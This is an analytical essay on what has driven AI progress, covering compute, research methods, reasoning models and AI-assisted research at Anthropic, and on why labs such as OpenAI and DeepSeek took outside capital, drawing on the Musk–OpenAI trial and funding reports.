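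The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods add a 2.1-fold gain each year, compute accounts for about 68% of the yearly growth in effective compute, and if they add a tenfold gain, it accounts for 41%. Compute was therefore a major cause of progress on either estimate, but nobody can say with confidence that it was a larger cause than better methods.

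### What forecasters expected

Forecasts are another way to test whether progress was unexpected. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. One set of questions was about how much slower the previous decade's progress would have been if inputs such as hardware had improved less. Because those questions were about the past, the answers are little evidence of how much compute the researchers thought future systems would need.

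The survey's forecasts of abilities are more useful. The researchers gave even odds that AI would write simple programs by about 2024 and a good high-school essay by about 2026. Language models were doing both by 2023. The researchers expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, around 2050, and it did so about 25 years early. But they were too optimistic about robots, which they expected to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. AI progressed faster than forecast where labs had plenty of text to train on.

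The MMLU forecasts that Chinchilla beat show a similar pattern. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned them in 2021 along with forecasts for three other tests.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.6% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
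| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had seen GPT-3 and the scaling laws, but they badly underestimated how well language models would do on the two tests. The mathematics result came from Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, given extra training on scientific text. Minerva answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. With one attempt per question it scored about 34%, still far above the forecast. Its success depended on size, better data and extra computing when it answered questions, so underestimating the effect of size explains only part of the forecasters' error.

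People who took compute very seriously could also underestimate how fast AI would progress. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when advanced AI would arrive by estimating how much compute it would take to train and when somebody could afford it. Cotra's median date was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated how fast methods would improve.

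### Limits on text, and new ways to use compute

Under the Chinchilla rule, a lab whose compute grows fivefold a year needs about 2.2 times as much text each year, and people don't write new text anywhere near that fast. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 41 trillion tokens, more than 80 times as many as OpenAI collected for GPT-3.

Labs can reuse text, filter it better or have models write more of it. Patel and Han note that most of the gains they measured came from selecting better text from the same web pages, which cannot continue forever. They did not test text written by models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers several possible shortages, including one in which AI needs millions of recorded examples of every job. It concludes that they would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

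As it had with Dota, reinforcement learning let labs rely less on human data. A language model can attempt a mathematical problem or write a program many times, and training reinforces the attempts that a computer marks as correct.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used model to combine this training with long reasoning before each answer. This reasoning uses compute every time someone asks a question. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer generates 51 times as many tokens as it would for the answer alone, and uses roughly 51 times as much compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore treats longer reasoning as a separate kind of scaling, which improves a model after its training is complete.

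Ho and a colleague estimated that the change to reasoning models improved some test scores as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A lab whose training compute grew fivefold a year would have needed about 17 months to achieve that increase. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that a sudden jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast, best describes the data on three of four measures. The fourth showed no acceleration. Labs changed several things within a few months, so these results can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning.

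METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. That length had been doubling about every seven months. By April 2026, it was doubling every three to four months, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation "definitely weren't expecting it to be such a clear trend".

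*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that AI progress depends less on compute than people believed, because reinforcement learning improved models while using a fraction of total training compute. This was a reasonable conclusion from the first reasoning models, but it leaves out the compute those models use to answer questions. How long the gains last also matters, because a lab can increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it is a small part of the budget. Once it is a large part, further growth costs as much as any other training.

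### Is research the constraint again?

In November 2025 Sutskever, who by then ran his own lab, argued that the field was returning to research. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. He argued that training text was finite and models still generalised much worse than people, so even 100 times more scale would not be enough.

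He already thought in 2017 that key ideas were missing, so he had mostly changed his mind about whether the shortage of ideas or of hardware was more serious. His lab had raised about $3 billion and was much smaller than its main rivals, which gave him a reason to hope that ideas would matter more than spending.

Some evidence from 2026 supports him. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved on earlier models much faster than the previous trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* recounts that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance", but withheld the details. The post suggests that Anthropic had probably also increased its training compute, so research and compute may both have contributed to the jump.

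METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It compared recent progress on an index of test scores with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was that recent progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

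METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without that help.

There is more doubt about how large the speed-up was than about whether it happened. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests had clear right answers, so the result may not apply to less well-defined work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

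Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's finding fits Sutskever's claim that research would drive progress, but it weakens his contrast between research and scaling. Anthropic's models now do some of the research, and a lab with more chips can run more of these models and test more of their ideas. It can therefore get better methods by spending more on computing.

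It is still unclear whether this could replace growth in hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a world in which AI improves itself while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes able to do more of the research, and to do more work per chip, fast enough. Otherwise, the tasks left to people will hold up progress, or the lab will have to spread the same computing over more and more tasks.

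In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, both happened fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. The result depended mostly on how quickly methods become more efficient, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. The model leaves out the compute that labs need for experiments and training runs, so a shortage of compute for either could still slow research down when AI does most of it.

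## Whether the need for capital explains the changes of ownership

OpenAI has given much the same reason for each change in its structure since 2019: AI had become expensive, and only investors could pay for it. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. Building leading AI systems takes billions of dollars.
2. Donors will not give that much.
3. The people who will provide it want a share of the profits.
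4. A nonprofit cannot sell such shares, so a lab that wants to keep up with the leaders needs a company that can.

If the first three steps hold, the last follows from the law. The first three are empirical claims, and they were truer at some times than at others.

### Did OpenAI need billions in 2019?

In December 2018, Altman emailed Musk that OpenAI had enough cash for about two years, so it was not running out when it announced its capped-profit company three months later. OpenAI published GPT-3 within those two years. Training it cost about $5 million, less than 4% of all the cash that donors gave. Donations could have covered that cost, but OpenAI used a cluster that Microsoft supplied, and buying such a cluster would have cost far more.

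The email is weaker evidence than it looks. Altman had been trying to raise the first round since the spring, so he may have counted money that investors had already promised. Two years is also a short time for a lab that has to plan data centres. A lab that waits until its money runs out also gets worse terms.

In 2019 the need for billions of dollars was a forecast, and it turned out to be right. By 2024 OpenAI was spending about $7 billion a year on compute, roughly 50 times the total its donors had given in cash.

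### Could donors have paid?

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put this question to Altman at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Molo pointed out that Stanford University had raised over $3 billion in a year. Altman replied that nothing he could have done would have put much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit. That is roughly what the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth at the time, so his answer was about how rich the nonprofit had become and leaves open whether donors could have paid for the research.

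Donations of $3 billion a year might have paid for OpenAI's computing until about 2023, but would have covered less than half of the 2024 bill. OpenAI also lacked the rich alumni that Stanford has built up over more than a century. Elon Musk, OpenAI's best-known donor, had promised to cover whatever the others did not give of a $1 billion pledge, but he testified that he gave $38 million.

Musk's donations also show that a donor can have a lot of influence without owning anything. He had been giving $5 million a quarter, and he stopped in 2017, the year he and the other founders fell out over control. Sutskever had worried about this before the lab opened, writing in a November 2015 text message that the work would become very stressful and that it would be "hard to stop" because Musk would be paying for it. A nonprofit that gets much of its money from one person is not clearly more independent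 than a company with many shareholders.

### What the trial decided

Musk's two main claims were that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the purpose for which he gave his money, and that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that Musk wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. He also wanted the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

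Musk did not object to all outside investment. He testified that Microsoft's capped investments of $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021 had not breached the trust, and that the "looting" came in 2023. This looks like a large concession to OpenAI, but it also helped his case, because he sued in 2024 and the legal deadline of two to three years would have ruled out a claim over a breach in 2019.

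On 18 May a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said there was substantial evidence for its finding, adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the verdict form shows that the jury answered only the questions about timing, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity.

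Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A win there on timing would still leave open whether the conversion was lawful.

The trial was more useful as evidence about motives. Witnesses testified under oath and lawyers read out private notes, though many of the witnesses had a lot of money at stake. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who criticised Musk on the stand, said his shares were worth more than $50 million.

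### Pay

OpenAI's founders needed money for people as well as for chips. Sutskever described OpenAI as "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas" in the same email where he estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. In his January 2018 email, which OpenAI later published, Brockman blamed pay for OpenAI's loss of staff and proposed growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

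If each of the 900 had earned $275,000, the salary OpenAI paid its founding team in 2015, the wage bill would have been about $248 million a year, almost twice what donors gave in OpenAI's whole history. A lab with that plan would have needed more money than its donors gave, even if its computers had been free.

A lab spends less cash on staff if it pays them partly in shares, which they accept in the hope that the shares will rise in value. But employees can't easily tell what their shares are worth until an outsider buys some. So a lab that pays its researchers in shares has a reason to bring in investors, regardless of how much it spends on compute.

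### Personal gain

The best evidence for Musk's lawyers came from Brockman's journal. In August 2017, a month after Sutskever's estimate, Brockman was choosing between a company and a nonprofit and wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Local News Matters reports that under a structure he and Sutskever proposed that autumn, each of them would have owned 11% of the company. Brockman now has a stake worth almost $30 billion and paid nothing for it. When Molo asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit, Brockman conceded that he had not.

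Brockman told the court that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. The entry does show that he already cared about getting rich before OpenAI had any investors. He and Sutskever likewise admitted to Musk that September that the prospect of a financial return had influenced them.

But although Brockman wanted the money, he apparently didn't want it enough to leave the lab. In the November 2017 notes that OpenAI published, he ranked a well-funded nonprofit above quitting to start something new. The nonprofit would have given him no shares, while the founder of a new company would normally own far more than 11% of it.

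The motive fits Altman less well. Bloomberg Government reports that he testified to having no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator.

### Control

Altman testified that Musk first suggested holding 90% of the equity and never asked for less than a majority. Musk said he needed control only at the start, but according to Altman he would not commit to that in a contract. This dispute over control explains why the founders failed to set up a company in 2017, and probably also why they gave the nonprofit's board control of the company they set up in 2019. It doesn't explain why they wanted a company at all, since a nonprofit's board can keep control without one.

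Musk's later behaviour is better evidence that founders choose companies for reasons besides capital. He was the world's richest man and could have paid for a nonprofit AI lab more easily than anybody else, but he made xAI, which he started in 2023, a for-profit company. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he agreed in court that an AI company run for profit, including xAI, "creates some safety risk". He said he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit, not to for-profit labs.

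### Competition with Google

Google's lead worried both OpenAI and its main investor. In December 2018 Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google unless its resources changed dramatically. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that Microsoft felt Google was leaving it behind and wanted to see where AI was going. He said Microsoft invested without expecting a profit. That may be true of 2019, when OpenAI had little to sell, but by 2023 Microsoft was planning for a return of $92 billion.

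Competition is part of the argument from capital, because it determines how much a lab needs. Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching older levels of ability, so a lab content to stay two years behind could spend a small fraction of what the leaders do. The leaders spend billions to keep up with rivals who are doing the same. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified for Musk, said that each company "feels that it needs to be in this race".

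OpenAI's founders could have chosen not to race, but they thought they had to because they believed that only a leading lab could influence how AGI turned out. Someone who rejects that belief can accept every number in this debate and still think that OpenAI should have remained a small nonprofit.

### DeepSeek, a lab that had a rich patron

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is a good test of the argument because it had no outside investors for its first three years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he runs, which already owned 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. He explained that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

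DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. Investors then wanted to buy in, but Liang turned them away, including the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba, according to Nover in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*. He reportedly feared that outside money might change DeepSeek's policy of giving its models away.

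Fifteen months later he changed his mind. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that about 20 billion yuan of this came from Liang himself. In July DeepSeek paused a second round, partly because Liang was annoyed that remarks attributed to him at an investor meeting had leaked. It closed that round in October at $15 billion, nearly double its target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The company may list in Shanghai early in 2027.

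Observers disagree about why DeepSeek sought outside funding. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, writes that the company "doesn't really need external funds", and mentions reports that it raised them to keep researchers whom rivals were tempting with stock options. The Information reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had alarmed DeepSeek. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, say that the company wanted money to expand, including by adding computing capacity.

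Gordon was writing in July, before the $15 billion round brought the total for the two rounds to about $22 billion. That total makes the claim hard to believe, because High-Flyer's last reported valuation was $8 billion. Liang had a fortune of $36 billion by July, but more than half of it came from the high valuation DeepSeek received in the June round, and he couldn't spend that part without selling shares. High-Flyer had enough money to fund DeepSeek in 2024, but probably not enough for what Liang planned in 2026.

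Minutes of the investor meeting support this, although neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed them. In Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang attributes every difference between Chinese and American AI to computing power. In The Low Down's transcript of the same meeting, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he adds that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality labelled data as its American rivals. But he also says that the data problem is mostly a matter of time and that DeepSeek already had enough capital to expand its labelling as fast as it could.

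DeepSeek's experience therefore supports the argument that the need for capital explains changes of ownership, although a wealthy patron let the lab do without investors for three years. Pay seems to have mattered as well, as it had at OpenAI.

According to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, every investor in the June round except China's state AI fund put its money into a partnership that Liang manages rather than into DeepSeek itself. These investors got no votes and cannot sell for five years, while the state fund got votes and is free to sell. Tencent accepted the worse terms even though it could have supplied far more money than the fund.

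### Labs and universities that stayed nonprofit

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and EleutherAI show what a lab can do without selling shares. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in Seattle in 2014. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. It became a nonprofit institute in 2023.

Both have trained language models and published everything about them, including the training data. The rule of 6 operations per parameter per token gives a rough idea of how far their models fell behind the largest ones in training compute.

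| Nonprofit model | Training compute | Large commercial model of about the same date | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B (February 2022) | 5.7 × 10²² FLOP | DeepMind's Gopher, 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 times |
| Ai2's OLMo 2 32B (March 2025) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 430 times |

Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but the direction is consistent with the other evidence on the cost of compute. Ai2 reported that its 2025 model slightly outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of model that had powered ChatGPT two years earlier. Researchers can use Ai2's model to study how it came to behave as it does, but it is less capable than the leading models.

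In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million for open models, a very large grant by academic standards. At its late-2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about a day and a half.

EleutherAI responded to the gap by shifting towards studying how models work and how to evaluate them, which takes much less compute, once other organisations were releasing large open models. A nonprofit can survive and do good research this way, but it can't do what OpenAI's founders wanted to do.

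Universities went through the same change on a larger scale. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By then the average industrial model had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic one. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which counted a broader set of notable models, attributed nearly 90% of those from 2024 to industry.

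Academics can still train small models. EleutherAI trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 64 GPUs in three days, and in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues reproduced it on 4 GPUs in 18 days. But by the usual rule, a run the size of Grok 4's would take well over a thousand years on 4 GPUs.

These figures fit the explanation based on capital very well, since universities had talented people and no shareholders, and they fell behind as compute became important. But here too, pay could be part of the explanation. Ahmed and colleagues also found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Some went for the salaries and some for access to chips, and the percentages don't show how many went for each reason.

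### A public laboratory

In July 2017 Sutskever compared AI to particle physics, where cleverness can't make up for an accelerator that is too small. Governments pay for particle accelerators, and the best-known example is CERN, a laboratory near Geneva that more than twenty countries fund in proportion to their national incomes. An AI laboratory funded the same way would need neither donors nor investors.

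The difficulty with a public AI laboratory is the price. CERN spent about 4.3 billion Swiss francs on the Large Hadron Collider over more than a decade. Anthropic spent about twice that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Proposals for public AI research have been small compared with the leading labs' spending. In the United States, a government task force in 2023 recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a shared research computer. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated in 2025 that a "CERN for AI" would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. The upper figure is about $13 billion a year, an eighth of the yearly average Anthropic has committed to pay until 2030.

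Rich countries could afford more. The US government spent about $26 billion on the Apollo programme, or more than $250 billion in today's money. But an AI laboratory run like CERN would face other obstacles. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008, and an AI laboratory on that schedule would be using chips several generations old. It would also have to compete for researchers with companies that pay them in shares. CERN's members let it publish its results for everyone because particle physics has little military use, but governments would be much less willing to share the most capable AI systems with each other.

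Public money would move control of a lab away from its founders, because a government that paid tens of billions of dollars would expect to decide what the lab builds and who may use it.

### Investors, caps and votes

The need for capital explains well why labs took on investors. OpenAI could have waited a year or two longer to do so, and DeepSeek did wait, but no lab has stayed at the frontier on gifts or one person's fortune. Labs spent part of the money on staff rather than chips, so "capital" here includes pay.

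It is less clear that the need for capital required OpenAI to remove the cap on returns. Microsoft put in about $13 billion under the old terms. From late 2024 investors insisted on a change, and OpenAI could not ignore them, but it might have offered everyone the same very high cap. At its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, a cap of 100 times the investment would have affected a new investor only if OpenAI became worth more than $15.7 trillion, several times the value of any company today. Such a cap would have cost investors almost nothing in any likely outcome and kept the principle that extraordinary profits belong to the nonprofit. No public document shows whether OpenAI tried to offer one.

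The people who ran OpenAI also had a financial interest in removing the cap, because it applied to employees' stakes as well as investors'. When OpenAI removed it, Brockman and hundreds of colleagues gained along with Microsoft. They may have agreed with the investors for good reasons, but they had no financial reason to bargain hard on the nonprofit's behalf.

The need for capital has even less effect on who holds the votes. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University who testified for OpenAI, told the jury that it is "pretty much the norm" for a large nonprofit to own for-profit affiliates. One of his examples was Hershey, the chocolate maker, which sells shares on the stock market while a charitable trust holds most of the votes. AI labs have raised far larger sums in much the same way. Amazon and Google paid billions for Anthropic shares that carry no votes, and Tencent accepted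 similar terms from DeepSeek.

How badly each side needs the deal seems to matter more. Founders who need expensive compute lose control mainly when they have few other places to get it. DeepSeek and Anthropic had more willing investors than they needed, so their founders could keep the votes. DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with when they asked Google for independence, and so did Adept's when they left for Amazon.
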